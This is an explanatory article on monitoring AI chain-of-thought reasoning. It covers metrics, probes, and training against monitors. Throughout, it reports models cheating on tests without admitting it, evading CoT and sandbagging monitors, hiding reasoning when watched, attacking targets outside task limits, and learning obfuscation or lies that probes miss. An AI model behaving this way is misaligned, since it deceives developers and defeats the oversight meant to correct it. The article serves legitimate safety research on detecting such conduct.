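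Sometimes a model's actions are better evidence than its chain of thought. UK AISI tested whether models would cheat by reaching a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model attempted it. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked.

Messages between agents matter because a plan can look harmless in each agent's record but prove harmful when the records are read together. Agents currently write to each other in text, which monitors can read. There is less evidence about this source than about the others. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra checks whether the model obeys unauthorised instructions on a message board, but this measures the model's conduct rather than a monitor's ability to follow a conversation.

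### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

In July 2025, about forty researchers from companies, government and universities argued that reasoning in text gives developers an unusual opportunity to monitor AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models.

A Transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use the results of lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but nothing travels from a high layer back down to a low one. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a single pass can't complete 500 steps that each depend on the one before, however long the prompt is. The model gets around this by writing a token, which goes back in at the bottom and starts another pass. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning,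 it can do up to 100,000 steps in sequence.

So a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues think people can usually read that text, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, though, and a model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people don't know.

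Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the need to do so. Both give a monitor reasoning to read, but the propensity is less robust because training could remove it, for example by penalising long reasoning.

A model that has to write out its reasoning for a hard task may still leave out a harmful decision. For example, an agent that needs forty dependent steps to plan a software migration has to write much of the plan down, but deciding to leave a security hole in step twelve may take only a single pass through the model's layers. The text can then accurately record the difficult work and still omit the decision the monitor is meant to catch. Korbak and colleagues accept this possibility. They think many of the most severe harms probably do need extended reasoning, especially those involving planning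 ahead and avoiding detection, but they treat the question as open.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell which factors were key to a model's answer, with a separate score for cases where the model needed its chain of thought to reach that answer. Monitoring failed in some of those cases too. This is consistent with the argument about layers, which implies only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text, but it is evidence against assuming that a hard task guarantees the relevant part will appear.

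Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning. A monitor only needs to predict something specific, such as whether the agent is about to tamper with a test, so an incomplete or partly misleading chain of thought may be enough. But a monitor can't use even a perfectly faithful chain of thought if it is written in a language the monitor doesn't know.

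### How researchers measure monitorability

The French example comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. Each of their 13 evaluations needs a way to establish the right answer without trusting the chain of thought.

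In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They might add a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer to a multiple-choice question is D. If the model picks D more often, the note influenced some of its answers, and the monitor should find signs of that in the reasoning.

Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. In one physics problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three sets of theorems that lead to the solution. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one of these sets.

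In an outcome-property evaluation, the result determines the label. For example, if the tests pass on an impossible programming task, the agent must have subverted them, and the evaluation tests whether the monitor could detect this.

The basic score is

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Models misbehave at different rates, and a measure that depended on those rates would mix the effects of good conduct and readable reasoning. But ignoring the base rate also makes the score a poor guide to live use. The monitor in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, scores 0.89 even when eleven of its twelve flags are wrong.

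Intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because nobody can say which individual answers the added note caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The smallest share of those hinted answers that the hint can account for is

(85% − 25%) / 85% ≈ 71%

A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets full marks for recall. This threshold is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers it caused and still get full marks. Guan and colleagues recommend questions that the model would rarely answer in the hinted way by chance, because they bring the two percentages closer together.

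Chance can also make a hint look effective when it isn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same metric to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, deals with this by using one set of responses to choose the problems and another to score the monitor. The metric's use in a report on an unrelated model suggests that it is spreading, though one example doesn't show that it has become standard.

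In METR's prototype evaluation of January 2026, agents attempt hidden side tasks, and METR measures both how well monitors catch them and how well the agents avoid being caught. At METR's false positive rate of 5%, catching 80% of the side tasks would give a g-mean² of 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). Unlike a hint in a multiple-choice question, this setup gives an agent a reason to hide its reasoning.

### What the first measurements found

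Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read only actions, only the chain of thought, or everything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only actions, even though they couldn't see tool calls or final answers. Full access was generally best, but there were exceptions in OpenAI's own training runs, where an agent's final response occasionally misled a monitor with text that seemed meant for a reward model.

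Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and reaches similar results. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computing, together with any small loss of ability, a monitorability tax. Whether companies would accept this tax on millions of requests is as much a commercial question as a technical one.

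Reinforcement learning harmed monitorability less than many researchers had feared. In training runs for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex run. Monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. Two runs are a small sample, and according to the study, training at a larger scale could still teach models to compress their reasoning.

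Monitors did worst on tasks where the tools didn't work and the agent could lie about having finished. They missed some real lies there, probably because such a lie takes no planning. In the other misconduct tests, the few misses that the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels. This fits fairly well with the account by Korbak and colleagues, in which misconduct that needs less reasoning is less likely to show up in the reasoning.

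Two easy changes could improve monitoring. A weak monitor did better when it used more compute on each case, and the extra compute helped more if the monitor could read the chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions, then showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies, also helped in many tests. However, all the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, so they may have been better at reading OpenAI's models than those of other companies.

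### Whether models can control what they write

Another way to assess how long this evidence may last is to ask a model to change its reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a set of more than 14,000 such tests built by OpenAI and three universities. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A model's controllability is the share of these instructions it follows, and a low score is good news for monitoring.

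Most of the models followed fewer than 10% of the instructions about their chains of thought, with rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of similar instructions about their final answers. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut the rate for chains of thought by more than a factor of ten, and telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised it by at most four percentage points. OpenAI presented this as a good result in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

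High controllability is only an indirect warning that a model's chain of thought may be hard to monitor. A model that can leave out a word may still be unable to leave out a plan it needs, and a model that can do both may have no reason to hide the plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the kind of instruction and the kind of evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most controllable model in one study and had the least monitorable chain of thought in the other, but a single model is weak evidence of a link.

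### GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring results didn't last a year. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring was also significantly weaker at most output lengths when the monitor had full context, including the model's actions.

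Controllability rose sharply:

| Model | Instructions followed, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's controllability also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier pattern. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and it doesn't think architecture changes explain the difference.

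OpenAI did find a correlation with Astra's ability to work without writing any reasoning, which bears on the argument from necessity. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more tasks this way than earlier models could, and tests by UK AISI suggest that the length of task it can manage, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. To use invented figures, if a model once had to write out its reasoning for tasks that take a person three minutes or more, and now has to only for those that take thirty or more, then whether it does so for tasks in between depends on propensity rather than necessity. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can also write less of it while reasoning is on.

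In testing, when researchers merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes shortened the text out of proportion and occasionally evaded a monitor that read only its chain of thought. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning tokens, only tool calls. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being detected, it could evade monitors built specifically to catch sandbagging. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide working steps inside innocent-looking text, so misconduct that needs long reasoning should still leave a readable trace, at least for now.

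OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misconduct against Astra and 73 against Sol. But a monitor may miss more misconduct in a less monitorable model. If the monitor's recall on Astra were a little under half its recall on Sol, it would produce these figures even if Astra behaved no better. A drop that large seems unlikely here because serious misconduct includes things like deleting cloud data or disabling a monitoring system, which are visible in the model's actions. The comparison is weaker evidence about subtler misconduct.

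When nobody asks Astra to hide its reasoning, the reasoning also contains plenty that a monitor could use. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and examined a group of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. In every one of these runs, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning, and it often went on to attack targets outside those limits.

Architecture may become a bigger problem for monitoring than it has been with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing a token. Four loops through the 100 layers in the earlier example would allow 400 steps without any text. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which other companies might take further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied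 that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them before releasing a model. OpenAI has published its results, but nobody has yet agreed on a score that would stop a release.

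A later OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which Inc. Russia covered, attributed the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save compute, as well as to greater ability. It also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring even better in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon "where it matters", though he grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the evasion followed an instruction to evade. But monitors are meant partly to catch models that try to evade them without being told to, and OpenAI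 wrote that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misconduct.

### Reading activations with probes

If models write less, a monitor can try to read what they compute. At each token, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, written h. The simplest probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

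p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A developer finds the weights w and the constant b by running the model on labelled examples of, say, honest and deceptive work, saving the activations and fitting the formula to the labels. This doesn't change the model's own weights.

This probe is attractive because it takes little compute. With 10,000 activations, it needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 100 billion, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in ten million. It also works when the chain of thought is blank.

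A probe gives a number without reasons, however, so a reviewer still has to work out what went wrong. It can also learn to respond to something that happened to accompany deception in the examples, such as a certain kind of task. Each probe is also specific to one model. Taylor, lead author of UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, wants researchers to measure whether a model's internal concepts drift during reinforcement learning. Such drift could make it harder to train good probes afterwards.

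The UK AISI report cites Kramár and colleagues (2026) as evidence that developers are starting to use simple linear probes for some production purposes, while more advanced ways of reading a model's internals remain experimental. OpenAI's multi-stage system of August 2026 suggests that probes can be useful in the first stage of a large pipeline. In September, however, OpenAI still listed activation monitoring as one of the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring it was investigating. UK AISI considers these methods a promising backstop that can't yet compensate for losses elsewhere.

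### What experts expect to lose

*Loss of Oversight* came out in May 2026, before Astra. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concluded that it probably will unless developers intervene.

Reasoning in hidden internal states is among the most serious threats to monitoring, since it would remove much of what monitors now read. Models that store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions, would likewise make incidents harder to investigate. Models already game some of their tests. UK AISI warns that several of these changes could compound, and that some losses may go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties they rely on.

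Taylor's own view of the present is milder. He thinks people can usually catch current models deliberately doing something bad, but that this may become harder.

The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text. The reports about Astra make that change seem less remote than it did in May, although looping a few times is far from abandoning text. The experts also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and being able to block or undo them, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, companies can tolerate losing much of their ability to monitor models, but otherwise they need stronger evidence before release that a model is safe.

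Some of that evidence comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The experts were divided on how much honeypots prove, and later results support the sceptics. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

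The remaining dispute is about training models to help their overseers, for instance by confessing to misconduct or reasoning more openly. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models come to need written reasoning less. Others doubted that models trained this way would be as open in real use, because a model that can game tests can also game this training.

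## Using a monitor's verdict as a training signal

A developer that monitors its training runs soon accumulates flagged trajectories. It can deal with each one separately, but the model may repeat the behavior, so the developer may be tempted to train the model to avoid being flagged. The monitor's verdicts then become a training signal, and the model starts to adapt to the monitor.

### A penalty for flagged conduct

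The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. Training then pushes the model to increase

R − λM

where R is the ordinary reward, M is the monitor's score for the trajectory, and λ (lambda) sets the price of a high score. A model can lower M by behaving better or by becoming harder to read, and the formula rewards both equally.

Suppose a model is learning to program. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, and cheating passes them 90% of the time. A pass earns 1, and the monitor scores 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. With invented flag rates, the average rewards are:

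| What the model does | Flagged | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Works honestly | 2% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Cheats openly | 95% | 0.90 | −0.05 | −8.60 |
| Cheats and hides it | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Doesn't attempt the task | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, both kinds of cheating pay equally well. With λ = 1, open cheating becomes the worst choice, but hidden cheating still earns twice as much as honest work. Honest work only comes out ahead when

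λ > g / d

where g is the extra task reward from cheating (0.50 here) and d is how much more often the monitor flags hidden cheating than honest work (0.08 here). So λ has to exceed 6.25. If the model gets better at hiding, d shrinks and the necessary penalty grows, until at d = 0 no penalty is large enough. The penalty also has an upper limit. False alarms cost honest work 0.02λ on average, so above λ = 20 the model does better by not attempting the task.

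Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so the table doesn't determine what a model will learn. If none of the model's attempts contains hidden cheating, the penalty may make it honest before it discovers this higher-reward option. What the model learns therefore depends largely on how widely it explores, how much the monitor misses, and how far training lets the model move from its starting point.

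### Penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and they reduced the model's reward if the text indicated a plan to cheat. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that the OpenAI researchers used the true labels for whether the model had cheated only for evaluation. These labels let the researchers tell whether the model was cheating less or just being flagged less often.

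Without the penalty, reasoning models often state a plan to cheat outright. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example, and cite the OpenAI study as evidence that a monitor can catch more misconduct by reading the reasoning than by reading actions alone. With the penalty, the chains of thought stopped triggering the monitor, but some of the misconduct continued undetected. This is obfuscation, a change in a model that hides misconduct from a check without removing it.

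Obfuscation leaves the developer worse off than if the training had simply failed. The model still cheats, and the developer can no longer rely on the same monitor to catch it after release. The developer also can't tell from a low flag rate whether the training worked or the model learned to hide its cheating.

OpenAI's proposed remedy was to penalise only what a monitor can see in the model's outputs and leave the chain of thought alone.

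### Penalties on outputs alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against a monitor that sees only the model's output can still obfuscate its reasoning, in two ways. First, the same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, each token depends on the ones before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding those answers will also reinforce the reasoning.

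In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer through a script. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. They penalised outputs that mentioned the script but never penalised the chain of thought. After training, the model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, so it must have been reading the script, but its chain of thought mentioned the script less often. The same happened with a mathematics task and with questions that came with a hint.

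The researchers tried two fixes. One used separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that training the output model couldn't alter the reasoning model. The other removed the part of the update that rewards reasoning for leading to a safe-looking output. Together, the fixes eliminated the problem in the puzzle task with little loss of reward and recovered most of the missing reasoning in the mathematics task. But on the hinted questions, they brought the reward close to zero.

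The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and they could succeed at the tasks without writing down the incriminating part of their reasoning. The effect may be weaker where a model needs the written reasoning to do the task. Still, a developer can't assume that its models' reasoning is unaffected just because its graders never read it. Korbak and colleagues had already warned of another indirect route. If the people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning, their reactions may influence the reward model, and training against that reward model then puts pressure on the reasoning even if the reward model is never shown it.

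### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given some graders in its reinforcement learning access to chains of thought. These graders were language models whose scores contributed to the reward. OpenAI discovered the error after building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it over past training. It also sent an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for comment.

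Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently not training against its own models' reasoning.

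The accident differed from Baker's experiment because the grading wasn't meant to punish bad intentions. But a grader that reads an alarming sentence may still lower the answer's score, which in effect adds a small, unintended penalty to the reward.

OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could and couldn't see the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference.
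- It followed the monitorability score through the affected stages of training, where it stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but didn't repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that exposed the chain of thought to graders on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

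OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern news of the accident alone would have caused.

The remaining concern is mainly about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That is 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The grader's average scores would hardly change, and neither would a monitorability score based on tests for other things. But over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish.

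OpenAI's comparison of graders also wasn't precise enough to rule out disagreement in about 1% of cases. The reviewer guessed that the run might have included ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected trajectories and the grader's score changed on 1% of those, the accident would have influenced training on 1.5 billion tokens. Even that could plausibly be more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

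The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress concerning material like this. Even if they had, monitors would probably still detect harmful actions, because the models would still reason about those actions in text. But researchers would have lost early evidence of what the models were inclined to do, and later models trained on their outputs might inherit the same inclinations.

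How reassuring this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company added information to its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but it withheld the scale of the training, saying this was commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered the post reasonable if readers give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but not at all convincing if they assume it reported selectively.

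Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one kind of mistake. Training on the outputs of earlier models, or the indirect effects of grading outputs, could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning. Redwood's broader complaint is that a company that can't reliably keep graders away from the reasoning may make similar mistakes when its models are more dangerous.

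### A lie detector that helps to label training data

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied when training with a monitor makes a model honest. Their method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), uses two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth. The developer trains a probe on a few expensive labels, runs it on the remaining data, and sends flagged responses to the expensive labellers.

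The dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened.

The experiment simulated the labellers. A truthful response was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, so the best-paid strategy was still to lie wherever the probe would miss it. The researchers then trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters in two ways. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how a reward model scores them. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of existing answers and doesn't try out its own. Three of the resulting models,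 each tested on the same 100 prompts, gave these results:

| Training | Probe's recall during labelling | Responses that were lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of responses when the probe's recall fell below about 75%. The reward values make this threshold surprising. If a model couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss, its average reward for lying at recall r would be

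2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

The expected reward for an average lie is below the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever the probe's recall, r, is above one third. A model that lies when recall is 70% must therefore be telling lies that the probe is unusually likely to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the deceptive models evaded the probe with very high probability. The DPO models lied less and more closely matched the labellers' average preferences, which suggests that they hadn't learned what the probe would miss.

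GRPO gave honest results when the probe was accurate enough, or when the researchers held the model close to a more honest starting point. For the second method they subtracted another penalty, so that training maximised

R − β × D

where D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original. At a recall of about 70%, raising β drove the share of lies towards zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

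Theory explains why β has such a strong effect. If training continued until the model could gain nothing more, it would multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by e^(a/β), where a is the difference in their rewards. Here an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so its odds would rise by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and 22,000 with β = 0.1. Real training stops earlier and often rescales rewards, so these factors shouldn't be taken literally. But they show how a small decrease in β can turn a lie the model almost never tells into its usual answer.

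The evasion was also imperfect. At very low β, the answers all followed the same odd, cautious template, which a human reader would notice quickly. Many lies from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time scored below the probe's threshold but well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would still have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The probe read the activations of the original model, whose weights stayed fixed. This made evasion harder to learn, because the trained model could evade the probe only by writing different text. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model would learn to disguise its own activations if a probe scored them throughout training.

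### How SOLiD changes with scale

The first study found no clear trend in how well SOLiD worked as models got larger. Larger models' activations separate honest from deceptive text more clearly, which helps the probe, but these models are also better at finding behaviour that is rewarded by mistake, which could make SOLiD work worse.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 405 billion parameters. With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in the largest. Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar trend when the probe's recall was high, but the results were noisier at lower recall.

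The improvement is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot. A probe that missed only 1% of lies would let through at most 1% of answers, even if every answer were a lie. The trained models' lies must have differed from those in the data, either because training had selected for evasion or because the models' own lies had always looked different. Either way, the probe's recall before training was a poor guide to its recall afterwards.

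A probe's accuracy also depends on the data it was trained on. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same dataset it was tested on flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. For every 100,000 honest responses from the Llama model, a developer would pay for about 300 unnecessary expert reviews with the first probe and between 3,700 and 14,000 with the others. With Qwen, the other probes would send so many honest responses to experts that the method would save little.

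A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged response a negative reward without asking an expert, which is very close to the penalty R − λM. It did almost as well as the full method when false alarms were rare, but each false alarm penalizes the model for an honest answer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the task as somewhat contrived, because each lie contradicts something in the conversation. A monitor that read only the text would catch these lies more easily than a probe would. They also didn't study reasoning models, so SOLiD provides little evidence about what would happen to a chain of thought.

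### The dispute over training on monitors

Cundy and Gleave found conditions in which training with a detector works, but they still thought it generally unwise to optimise against monitoring metrics. The argument for keeping some checks out of training is that a developer needs at least one measure of misconduct whose low scores it can trust, and training on a measure makes its low scores harder to trust.

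The opposing argument is that finding misconduct has limited value if nobody can use the finding to improve the model. A commenter in the discussion of Steinhardt's oversight assistants made this point. The commenter said that training against unwanted concepts in a model's internals seemed a bad idea, but that training against an AI investigator that searches for bad behaviour might be acceptable. Steinhardt replied that a sufficiently powerful overseer could be hard to deceive. The commenter countered that as models become more capable, they could learn to deceive even an overseer that grades better than any person.

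Korbak and colleagues also consider it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising some of a model's reasoning could make it substantially safer. If this greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, a developer could, in their view, reasonably accept the loss.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer would notice obfuscation. Researchers at OpenAI and FAR.AI knew which behaviour was bad, so they could count the cases that the monitor missed. A company can sometimes do the same for common, easily checked misconduct. For example, if its model often deletes failing tests, staff can compare files before and after a run without using the monitor. Training on flags is then a reasonable experiment, because staff can measure independently whether it worked. Nobody has such a measurement for rare, deliberate deception. The monitor may be the developer's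 only source of evidence there, so using it as a reward risks making that evidence unreliable for an improvement that the developer couldn't confirm.

Developers may start training on monitors' verdicts to save money before there is enough evidence to know whether they should. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt something like SOLiD because it needs fewer expensive labels.

### Rewarding readable reasoning

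Another possibility is to reward a model for reasoning that a monitor can use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that carries information about the model's output. It treats monitorability as something that training can improve, and disputes that training pressure inevitably produces obfuscation.

Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property that a monitor looks for in the output, such as cheating. The symbol I(O; Z | X) stands for how much Z tells a reader about O when the reader already knows X. It splits into two parts:

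I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right is the information the monitor needs, and the second is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output. A developer can reward the total without labelling any misconduct, but the total can rise while the first term falls. Suppose the reasoning carries 3 bits of information about the output, 1 of them about cheating. After training, it might carry 4 bits with only half a bit about cheating, because the model describes its code in more detail and writes less about the tests.

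The researchers exclude this case by assuming that training adds relevant information and never removes any. Under that assumption, monitorability can't get worse for any property. But obfuscation removes relevant information, so the assumption would need testing in every setting where a model gains from hiding something.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) collects many other proposed techniques for keeping reasoning readable. It notes that few have been tested empirically and that they may make training less efficient or the model less capable.

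### Repairing, filtering and holding out

Developers can also use a monitor's findings without turning them into a reward. If a monitor catches a model exploiting a faulty test, the developer can repair the test. The exploit then no longer earns reward, even in attempts where the model would have hidden it from the monitor.

Repair can succeed with a monitor that would be much too weak to use as a penalty. Suppose the monitor catches only 5% of the attempts that exploit a certain fault. If the model exploits the fault 100 times and the detections are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

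1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Developers can repair a fault after the monitor catches a single exploit of it, whereas penalising only the caught exploits would leave the other 95% unpunished. But detections may not be independent, and a model that never mentions a fault may exploit it indefinitely. Korbak and colleagues warn that repeated repairs could also put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought. Developers fix the faults that models write about and leave the others, so over several training runs, the remaining faults favour models that exploit them without writing about them.

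Deleting flagged trajectories has an effect similar to penalizing them, because the cheats the monitor misses stay in the data and still earn their reward. This was how the always-approved outputs came to dominate in the 62-round example. It is safer to remove the whole task after a flag, along with every attempt at it. This also removes the missed cheats, but the model can no longer learn from the honest attempts.

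A developer that does train on a monitor can keep a second one out of training to check the result, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and each monitor catches 90% of the cheating. The developer trains on the first monitor until its flags almost disappear. Ignoring false alarms, the flag rates might look like this:

| Result of training | Runs with cheating | First monitor's flags | Second monitor's flags |
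|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| The model behaves better | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| It hides from the first monitor only | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| It hides from both | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A second monitor can reveal that the model is hiding bad behaviour from the first, but it can't distinguish good behaviour from bad behaviour hidden from both. It is therefore most useful when it reads something different, such as the model's actions when the first monitor reads the model's reasoning.

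A held-out monitor also loses some of its independence whenever the developer acts on its verdict. Choosing the least-flagged of five versions of a model passes at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information from the monitor to the released model. Using a yes-or-no verdict as the reward for each of 100,000 training attempts could pass up to 100,000 bits. Occasional release decisions therefore compromise the monitor far less than training on its verdicts does, but a developer that makes hundreds of these decisions should expect the monitor to become less informative.

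### OpenAI's rule for graders

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that combine several of these options. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also recommends using agents and human reviewers to clean up training datasets, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

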